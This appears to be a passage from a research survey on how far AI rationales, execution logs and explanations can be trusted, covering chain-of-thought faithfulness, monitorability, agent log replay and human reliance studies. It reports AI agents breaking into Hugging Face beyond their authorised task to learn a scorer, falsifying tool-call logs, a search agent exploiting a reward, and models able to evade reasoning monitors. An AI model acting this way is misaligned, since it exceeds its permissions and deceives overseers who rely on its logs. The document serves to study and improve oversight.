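2. They recorded how often it reached the same final answer as in the original response. This share is the value, $V(s)$, of the text so far.
3. They repeated the process with the step included, which gives $Q(s,a)$.
4. They subtracted one from the other to get the step's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake. In one check, it considered an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. In the other, it questioned the coordinates of point A and found a sign error, which raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Both checks began with "Alternatively, maybe" and looked equally important.

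Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In responses from Qwen3-1.7B without its long-reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps qualified. They then asked four language models, including Qwen3-1.7B itself, to find these steps from the text.

Du and colleagues scored the results by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the consequential steps come near the top of a judge's ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the measured advantages contain random error, so they also estimated the highest realistic score. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of that estimate.

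Du and colleagues also trained judges to predict the values and calculated each step's advantage from the predictions. This helped mainly with wrong answers. On new problems from the same datasets, the trained judges scored 0.28–0.30 for wrong answers, about half the realistic maximum. For correct answers, they scored 0.065–0.10, against a realistic maximum of 0.51–0.64. Wrong answers may be easier because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model states an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

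All the judges were language models, so these results don't show how well people would do. The experiment also covered only mathematics and fairly small models. Still, the results suggest that the most dramatic sentence in a rationale may not be the turning point.

A step can have a low advantage and still be necessary. When the model finishes the reasoning 50 times without a step, it may write an equivalent one almost every time. In the library example, it would probably compute 3 × 12 again, so the written calculation would score close to zero even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues make this point about logic problems but seem to overlook it when they discuss long reasoning. With long reasoning switched on, the share of responses that were likely from the first step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the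 response began, but the figures could equally mean that the model needs its reasoning and nearly always completes it successfully.

The same method, applied to Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning on 100 moral dilemmas, detected a consequential step (one that made the answer noticeably more likely) 58% of the time without a hint and 15% of the time with one. A response could therefore pass the hint test as faithful by mentioning the hint, even if none of its written steps, including that mention, was consequential.

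### When written reasoning is hard to fake

An imperfect rationale can still be useful. As noted in the Kampala discussion, models' explanations of their own behaviour help other models predict it. If a model's rationale for refusing a request is that the request involved a weapon, an observer can predict that the model will refuse similar requests, then test the prediction. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the rationale describes the computation behind the refusal, but it may be enough for someone who wants to know what the model will do next.

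A model that needs to write out a long calculation to solve a problem can't easily replace it with an unrelated story and still get the right answer, which limits how misleading that kind of reasoning can be. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by the research organisation METR that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Jia and Mu's results fit this pattern, since a false step did more damage on harder tasks.

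This protection applies mainly to steps the model needs to write out to reach its answer. It may need to write out the intermediate sums in a budget, for example, but it can choose a supplier because of a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint.

Until recently, models were also bad at changing their reasoning when instructed to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study that gave more than 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The models followed these instructions 0.1% to 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% for instructions about the final answer. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word in its reasoning, wrote that this was a mistake, and then used the word four more times.

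Longer reasoning and harder tasks reduced this control further. This is encouraging for anyone who reads the reasoning to catch misconduct, but a model that can't avoid a word on request may still leave out something that influenced its answer.

### Why monitorability needs its own evidence

A monitor may not need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. A security team checking whether an agent planned to delete files needs reasoning that reveals the plan, even if that reasoning omits many other influences. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a particular behaviour. It depends on the observer as well as the model, because the observer may miss evidence that is in the text.

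Li and colleagues argued in November 2026 that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. Their first case study used 200 tasks in which a model looked for security flaws in code. Probes could detect from DeepSeek-14B's activations whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a vulnerability. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes could have been detecting the words the model had just processed.

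An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. When Li and colleagues removed the activation pattern linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The difference was borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that the pattern had some influence on the answer.

They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked them to grade the analysis. The jury matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that hidden null characters in text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three models accepted this, but the flaw couldn't occur because the functions involved all stop at the first null character.

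Two human experts agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them, which suggests that a competent reader could find the necessary information in the text. However, the jury was judging whether the analysis was correct, not what had caused it. The case shows clearly that monitors can fail even when they have all the relevant text. It is less informative about faithfulness, because the evidence that the reasoning was faithful was already weak.

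The second case study used hints from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer, so the reasoning may have added nothing to the monitor's performance. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. Neither result shows whether the reasoning was faithful.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers name the behaviour they want to detect, specify whether the monitor receives raw reasoning or a summary, and compare the monitor with a simple baseline on new cases. Running the same monitor without the reasoning would also be useful. If it performs equally well, the reasoning isn't what makes the behaviour detectable.

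### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

The March 2026 evidence predates a change in OpenAI's newest models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. Even a monitor with the full context generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol when the two models wrote similar amounts.

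OpenAI also reported that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so but not how often it would unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the view that reasoning is harder to fake when a task requires it.

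In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor. In an incident investigation, innocent-looking reasoning from Astra is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than the same reasoning from a model that is easier to monitor.

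## What does a log of searches and tool calls show?

An investigator who doubts a model's written reasoning can compare it with a log of what the system did. The software around a search assistant sends each prompt to the model and runs each search, so it can record both in an execution log. The software around an agent, a system in which the model chooses a series of actions, can keep the same kind of log. Because the software writes the log rather than the model, the log is usually better evidence of what happened than a rationale is, but it is much weaker evidence of why it happened.

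### What goes into a log

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that can restart an agent from an earlier step. The system writes a separate record for each call to the model or to a tool, such as a search engine. A model record contains the messages sent, the settings, descriptions of the available tools, and the response. A tool record contains the tool's name, the inputs, the returned value, and any error.

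*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) uses logs that also include timestamps and enough of each request to send it again word for word. Its public collection has 10,056 sessions and 241,674 model calls, about 24 per session. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the sampling settings a developer asked for and the ones the software sent.

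Here is a short constructed log.

| Entry | Content | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | Model version; temperature 0.7; instructions; two tools; "When did Makerere University open?" | What the system asked, and with which settings | Whether the same request would get the same reply again |
| 2. Model output | Search for "Makerere University founded" | The model requested this search | Why it did so |
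| 3. Tool result | Passage [1]: "Makerere opened in 1922 as a technical school." | The search returned this passage | Whether the passage is true |
| 4. Model output | Open the university's history page | The model requested the page | Whether it needed the page |
| 5. Tool result | Error: timed out | The page did not load | What the page says |
| 6. Model call | Everything above, as input | Passage [1] was in the input | Whether the model used it |
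| 7. Model output | "It opened in 1922 [1]. I confirmed this on the university's website." | The system gave this answer | Where the model got the year |

The log proves that the last sentence of the answer is false, which a reader couldn't have known from the answer alone, but it doesn't prove that the year came from passage [1].

Entry 6 matters because a search result in the log may not be in the model's input. On long runs, some systems shorten or drop old results to save space, so an investigator should check the input to the final call.

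Logs can also have gaps. The logging method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, records only the exchanges that the agent software exposes. If a log contains no search, the model may still have searched somewhere the log doesn't cover.

### Running part of the log again

A developer can test whether passage [1] mattered by removing or changing it, as in context attribution. With an agent, this means restarting the run partway through.

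1. Software restores everything before the chosen point from the log. It returns the recorded responses and search results without contacting the model or the search engine, and resets any files the agent had changed.
2. The developer alters one result, for example by changing 1922 to 1951 in passage [1].
3. The model runs live from there.

The last step has to run live, because if the software also took the later responses from the log, it would reproduce the old answer no matter what the developer had changed.

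Without passage [1], a live model might run a search it didn't run the first time and find 1922 on another page. It would then give the same answer, even though the original answer may well have come from passage [1]. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the tools run again, from a controlled replay with fixed tool responses. A controlled replay prevents changes on the web from affecting the result, but the developer has to decide what the software should return when the agent makes a search that isn't in the log.

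Random sampling makes single replays unreliable. Suppose the model answers 1922 in 95% of replays with the original passage and 60% without it. If the developer ran one replay of each kind, both would give 1922 57% of the time (0.95 × 0.60), which would hide a large effect. The developer needs many replays, including some with nothing changed.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's outputs more repeatable, but *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents with recorded runs, notes that they can still vary. Fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, doesn't guarantee identical outputs either.

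Replaying a log also requires the original model, and providers retire old versions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label search agents' logs until Anthropic began phasing out access to it. They checked that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly agreed with it, then used the newer model for later judgements. Researchers can switch labelling models this way, but replaying a log with a different model doesn't explain what the original model did.

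### When the reasoning doesn't match the actions

Some problems are visible in a log without a replay. Zhou and colleagues studied search agents whose logs contain four kinds of text: reasoning, search queries, retrieved information and the final answer. They checked three points where these should agree. The table gives an invented example of a mismatch at each point, and the share of HotpotQA cases with no mismatch there.

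| Comparison | Example of a mismatch | Search-R1 | ReSearch | DeSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and next search | The model writes that it needs the opening year, then searches for the number of students | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Retrieved text and next reasoning | The passage gives 1922, and the model writes that it found no date | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Last reasoning and answer | The reasoning ends with 1922, and the answer is 1924 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

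These are the 7-billion-parameter versions of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two comparisons, and for the third, software searched the reasoning for the answer's key words. Zhou and colleagues write that all the agents' searches matched their reasoning well, but DeSA's score of 0.26 contradicts this. The agents were much closer in accuracy, at 42% for DeSA, 43% for Search-R1 and 41% for ReSearch.

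The most extreme case was a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. On Natural Questions, it answered 48.8% of questions correctly, slightly more than the ordinary version, but the answer appeared in the preceding reasoning only 3.2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues read some of its logs and found that it often searched again without discussing the results, until it reached the search limit and had to answer.

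That agent probably used what it found. In the same comparison, a model answering directly without search got 13.4% right, and training is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The retrieved text was in the agent's input, so it could affect the answer even if the reasoning never mentioned it. If the reasoning doesn't match the retrieved text, the written account is incomplete or wrong, but the model may still have used the text.

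Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with an added reward for reasoning that reflected the retrieved text. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the score for such reasoning rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same model provided the reward and the final score, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce what that model scores highly. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the score reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%. They interpret this as the agent learning to exploit the reward.

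### Evidence that agents gathered and didn't mention

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, applied a similar idea to scientific work. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields, such as identifying a dissolved metal or simulating a material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in a sample of the logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that referred to each other. Each label had to include a quotation from the log, and software checked that the quotation appeared in the log.

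In 68% of the sampled logs, an agent gathered a result without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The labels agreed well with human labels on 25 logs.

The 68% is a share of logs, so a log could count even if the agent used nine results and passed over only the tenth. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, where the agents did best. Many results in such tasks may need no discussion, such as confirmation that a file has been saved. The 60% rate in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying, because ignoring a test result there may lead to a wrong answer, such as misidentifying a metal.

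The logs support the claim that the agents' written reasoning often lacks the steps of a scientific argument. Ríos-García and colleagues go further and conclude that the agents don't reason scientifically, but as with Search-R1, a result can influence a model that never mentions it. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

They also used replay, starting new runs from part of an earlier run's log. Software repeated the logged tool calls to restore the files and simulated experiments to their state at that point. In tasks with a set procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above normal. In the harder tasks, the logs helped only when they contained all but the last one or two steps. A developer who replays a successful log from near its end may therefore learn little about whether the agent could reach that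 point again.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

These studies used logs that researchers had set up for the purpose, but investigators of a real incident have to use whatever logs they can get. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' conduct.

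The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of an unsanctioned message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators could trace a message on the board to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They did this for a random sample of 100 messages to estimate how much was missing, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

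The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

#### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

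The agents' actions give this reading some independent support. Days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the data they needed to submit, so they had little need to steal it. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included that check. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points out that ExploitGym's public code does include one, which would make the belief a reasonable inference.

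According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%, which OpenAI took as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve them. One would also expect this figure if agents with easier tasks finished without needing help. It is little evidence of whether an agent wanted a real solution or a way to fool the scorer.

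The transcripts show more clearly what the agents knew. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, including one that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such concerns rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

#### How far to trust the record

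Some agents had tampered with the log itself, falsifying records of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. A log is independent of the model only if the model can't alter the software that writes it.

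The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts. It made mistakes, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that it was covering for them, though METR found no specific case of lying.

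OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions in scope, and could remove non-public information from the report. One LessWrong commenter argues that nobody should call such a report independent. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the report. Readers have to take that on trust, although OpenAI supplied far more transcripts when the investigators asked.

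How training had produced the behaviour was also out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself had called for investigations to cover this.

The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, which was the biggest obstacle to explaining the agents' motives. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access, the investigators could have restarted agents from just before they joined the attack and told them that no scorer would read their transcripts. If most had joined anyway, that would have been strong evidence against METR's explanation.

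## Do people judge answers better when they see these explanations?

METR's investigators had days to study the agents' logs, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often spends only a minute or two on the answer. Researchers test whether citations, confidence displays and written reasons help in that time by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

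### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, underreliance means rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses "overreliance" for leaving a decision to a system when that is inappropriate. Nobody relies appropriately every time, so experiments compare how often each occurs over many answers.

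The usual measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured it with 308 people answering two-option questions. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so each overall figure below is the simple average of the figures for right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when model was right | Agreed when model was wrong | Agreed overall | Accuracy overall |
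|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

When people saw sources, they agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall agreement fell by less than two points.

Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on how often the model is right. If that share is $q$, and people agree with right answers at a rate $a_R$ and with wrong ones at a rate $a_W$, then

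$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

When half the answers were wrong, people judged answers more accurately with sources than with explanations. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the order would reverse, with an accuracy of 69.2% for sources and 72.1% for explanations. The two would be equal if the model were right about three-quarters of the time. This calculation doesn't predict real use, because people who rarely see an error may well check less. But it shows that the display that works best in an experiment with many wrong answers may not be the one that works best with an accurate model.

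### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues selected 12 questions that fewer than half of their pilot participants had answered correctly without help, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. This is probably why people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers were shown on their own.

US adults recruited online each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", an invented model whose replies the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. A reply could include a paragraph of supporting details (the "explanation"), three links, both or neither. Each participant saw all four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

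The explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but the evidence for each effect separately is weaker, and Kim and colleagues don't list the six-point rise for right answers among their significant effects.

Adding an explanation and sources also made people more confident in their own answers when the model was wrong. Their average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.61 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 25.6%.

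Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, and participants opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful or suspicious ones may account for some of this gap. Even people who opened a link were usually wrong in these cases, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The citation audits found that many commercial systems provide worse links.

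Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

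An earlier, smaller study by the same team let 16 people question ChatGPT freely. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a right answer. In a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on a Go board, one participant accepted ChatGPT's total until they checked sources and found that it had assumed the wrong board size.

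### Trust in random citations

Even an irrelevant citation can make an answer more convincing. In a 2025 conference paper, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and software cut them to at most three sentences.

Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and cited the top results. For others, it cited pages it had found for earlier participants' questions. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 10.

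People rated answers with citations higher than answers without any, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with relevant citations more than answers with random ones, but they didn't trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and they tended to give those answers lower ratings, which the paper's abstract describes as a decrease in trust when participants checked. The experiment can't show whether checking lowered trust, because Ding and colleagues didn't randomly assign who would check. They theorize that people check because they already distrust an answer, but seeing a bad source could also lower trust.

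The experiment measured trust but not whether it was deserved, because nobody scored the answers for accuracy. Participants may also have known the answers to some of their own questions. The result for random citations is still worrying, because an unrelated page gives a reader no reason to believe the answer.

### Uncertainty by word, step or whole answer

A confidence display could help people decide which answers to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three kinds of display with a version that had none. Their 192 participants, 48 per version, did not have medical jobs. They answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong by design. They could open links in the answers or search Google in a panel beside the answers.

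The token display shaded words red, with darker shades for words whose tokens were less probable. The step display drew the answer as a central claim connected to arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. The whole-answer display showed a single uncertainty score as a bar. The scores in the last two displays came from asking the model how uncertain it was.

| Display | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
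|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.674 | 0.657 | 4.25 |
| Token | 0.730 | 0.648 | 4.16 |
| Step | 0.669 | 0.646 | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 0.657 | 0.617 | 4.09 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The token display significantly increased agreement with the model, but by similar amounts when the model was right (from 0.827 to 0.886) and when it was wrong (from 0.517 to 0.573). When half the answers are wrong, the gain in accuracy on right answers and the loss on wrong ones roughly cancel out. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same increases in agreement would have raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, but only because agreeing would usually have been correct.

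Marking doubtful words made people agree more, possibly because a model can give high probabilities to every word of a false claim, which leaves most of the text unmarked and makes it look safe. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others found it distracting.

Participants checked answers less when they saw the step display. They opened a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without any display, and also searched the web less. Their agreement with the model barely changed. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the display's diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. The diagram would be a poor substitute because it and its scores came from the same model as the answer.

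The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the paper also reports link-clicking rates for the step display of 0.118 when the model was right and 0.204 when it was wrong, which can't average to 0.318. The level of detail also may not have caused the difference, since the displays computed and drew uncertainty in different ways. The researchers defend this choice as realistic, because each level of detail calls for its own methods. The experiment is therefore more useful for choosing between these three designs than for predicting how another step-by-step display would work.

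### Evidence in the same window

Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants, also recruited online, each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. The model was wrong about half of the claims.

One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose "use AI prediction" or "do more research". They had five minutes per claim.

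People used the model's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The three groups didn't differ significantly, so the explanations didn't detectably help or harm. People were also more likely to use verdicts with high certainty scores (62.6%) than those with low scores (46.5%).

Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In the group without explanations, 83% opened both documents every time, but only 55% and 57% did in the two groups with explanations. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, much as the step display did in the medical experiment.

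An explanation can quote the evidence and still misrepresent it. In one example, the claim was that a windmill would never generate as much energy as it took to build. An explanation of the model's uncertainty presented the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as evidence for the claim, but they came from a headline that said a professor had *not* said this. A reader who opened the document could see the mistake.

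Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let participants evaluate the model's output successfully. This is plausible because participants opened the documents at a high rate, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. The documents also had no named sources, and some participants judged them by whether they contained statistics, so they might have judged a document with invented figures favorably.

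The paper reports that, across all participants, people who trusted the model more also used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.425, but it reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Since the groups had similar levels of trust and agreement, these results can't all be right, and a sign error seems likely.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what people had to do.

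| Experiment | Questions | Decision | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Facts that people often get wrong | Choose one of two answers | Opened a link for 26% of answers with links |
| Ding and colleagues | Participants' own | Rate trust from 1 to 10 | Checked citations for 9.8% of answers with them |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Difficult medical questions | Answer yes or no | Opened a link in 56% of cases with no uncertainty display |
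| Warren and colleagues | Claims from fact-checking sites | Use the verdict or do more research | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |

The choices people are given can change how much overreliance an experiment finds. In the experiment with Theta, people who doubted an answer had to choose the opposite one, while in the fact-checking experiment they could ask for more research. That is a much easier way to reject a verdict, so the 35.7% of wrong verdicts that people used in the fact-checking experiment isn't comparable with the 68–83% of wrong answers that people agreed with in the Theta experiment.

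People also check more when it takes less effort. Opening a box on the same page is quicker than reading a website, and the fact-checking explanations showed people which document to look at. In the medical experiment, the search panel was always visible, and participants had to report what they had based each answer on, which may have reminded them to check. The medical subject alone doesn't explain their high rate of checking, because Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study of health questions in which people clicked links only about 7% of the time.

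Incentives may matter too. Kim et al. and Warren et al. paid participants a fixed amount, so those who spent longer checking earned less per minute. A doctor or journalist has more to lose from a mistake, but usually has other work waiting.

The findings on explanations may conflict less than they seem to. People agreed with wrong answers 4.6 points more often when Theta explained them, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of overreliance. In the fact-checking experiment, people used wrong verdicts 4.0 points more often when the verdict was explained than when it wasn't (39.5% against 35.5%). With about 70 people per group, that experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. People who saw explanations of uncertainty used wrong verdicts less often (32.1%), but this difference may also be due to chance.

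There is better evidence that sources help when they are accurate and people read them. Random citations can increase trust only because readers don't open them or don't care what they find. So a designer who sees trust rise after adding links can't tell from that whether people are judging answers better.

### PaperTrail and the limits of distrust

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed kind of citation with professionals. Its system splits a model's answer and the research papers behind it into individual claims, then matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support. It also marks claims in the papers that the answer leaves out, which ordinary citations can't reveal.

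Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each did two editing tasks based on four papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary links from sentences to source text for the other. One task was to improve a 300-word summary written by a model, and the other was to revise a defence of one of the papers against likely criticism.

PaperTrail made people trust the model less. The average rating fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, a statistically significant difference. But people kept about as much of the model's text as before. The researchers measured this by counting how many words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft $x$ into the final version $y$:

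$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Here $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the two texts, not counting common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The average score was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail.

This score measures how much people edited, not whether they made the right edits. Suppose a draft has 150 words that count toward the score, and its only error is a wrong crew size. Correcting that number gives a score of 0.99, almost the same as leaving the draft unchanged, while rewriting every sentence but keeping the wrong number gives a low score. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people make better edits without changing the average score, and the study's main measures wouldn't have detected the improvement.

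Participants' comments support the simpler explanation that they didn't have time to act on their doubts. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and over half the participants mentioned time pressure. One said the time limit made them depend on the model more. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary version, and one found it cluttered on a small laptop screen.

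The study has other limits. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 participants, mostly because they had rushed, entered gibberish or suffered from delays. They also excluded anyone who already knew the papers well, so the remaining participants were experts working with unfamiliar material. The matching also has errors. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the claim extractor found 88% of the claims that human annotators marked, but 37% of the claims it extracted matched none of theirs. Many of those were valid claims that the annotators hadn't listed separately.

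### What is a reviewer's verdict worth?

These experiments study people who use explanations to judge answers, but one person's judgment can also be evidence for someone else. When a system labels an answer "checked by a reviewer", readers need to know how the reviewer judged it.

One risk is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook information that contradicts it. A reviewer may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Warren and colleagues mention other causes of overreliance, including a wish to avoid responsibility for the decision.

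#### Judging before seeing the answer

A high rate of agreement with a model's wrong answer doesn't prove automation bias, because people may have believed that answer already. Suppose 100 reviewers answer a question without help and 55 get it wrong. Another 100 similar reviewers see the model's wrong answer first, and 78 of them give it. The model seems to have misled 23 of those 78, or about half of the 45 who would otherwise have been right.

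None of the three experiments that measured agreement recorded people's own answers first, so their agreement rates mix these two groups. An organisation can separate them by having reviewers write down a judgement before they see the model's, which researchers call a form of cognitive forcing. Reviewers can then compare their own judgement with the model's answer, which may make a disagreement easier to notice. Writing a judgement first takes longer, so an organisation might require it only for a random sample of ordinary answers and for all high-stakes ones.

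#### Expertise and time

A reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a mistake. One participant in the medical experiment said they had checked answers carefully on the web and felt very confident, but they got only half of them right. General expertise may not be enough. Several of the NASA researchers wanted to read the papers before editing, and one said that people should have brought papers they already knew well.

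What reviewers see also affects how much expertise they need. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, give an invented example in which a model wrongly removes a comment as a personal attack and explains that it contains a swear word. A reviewer who reads only that explanation might approve the removal, but one who sees the quoted comment would find that the writer used the word to praise some barbecue.

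One study compared the passages that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 quoted as evidence with passages chosen by people. On questions about scientific claims, GPT-4's quotations had an F1 score of 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On health questions, the gap was much smaller (0.37 against 0.29). Checking quotations should therefore catch many errors in some tasks and few in others. However, the study didn't test human reviewers, who wouldn't have a list of the right passages to compare with.

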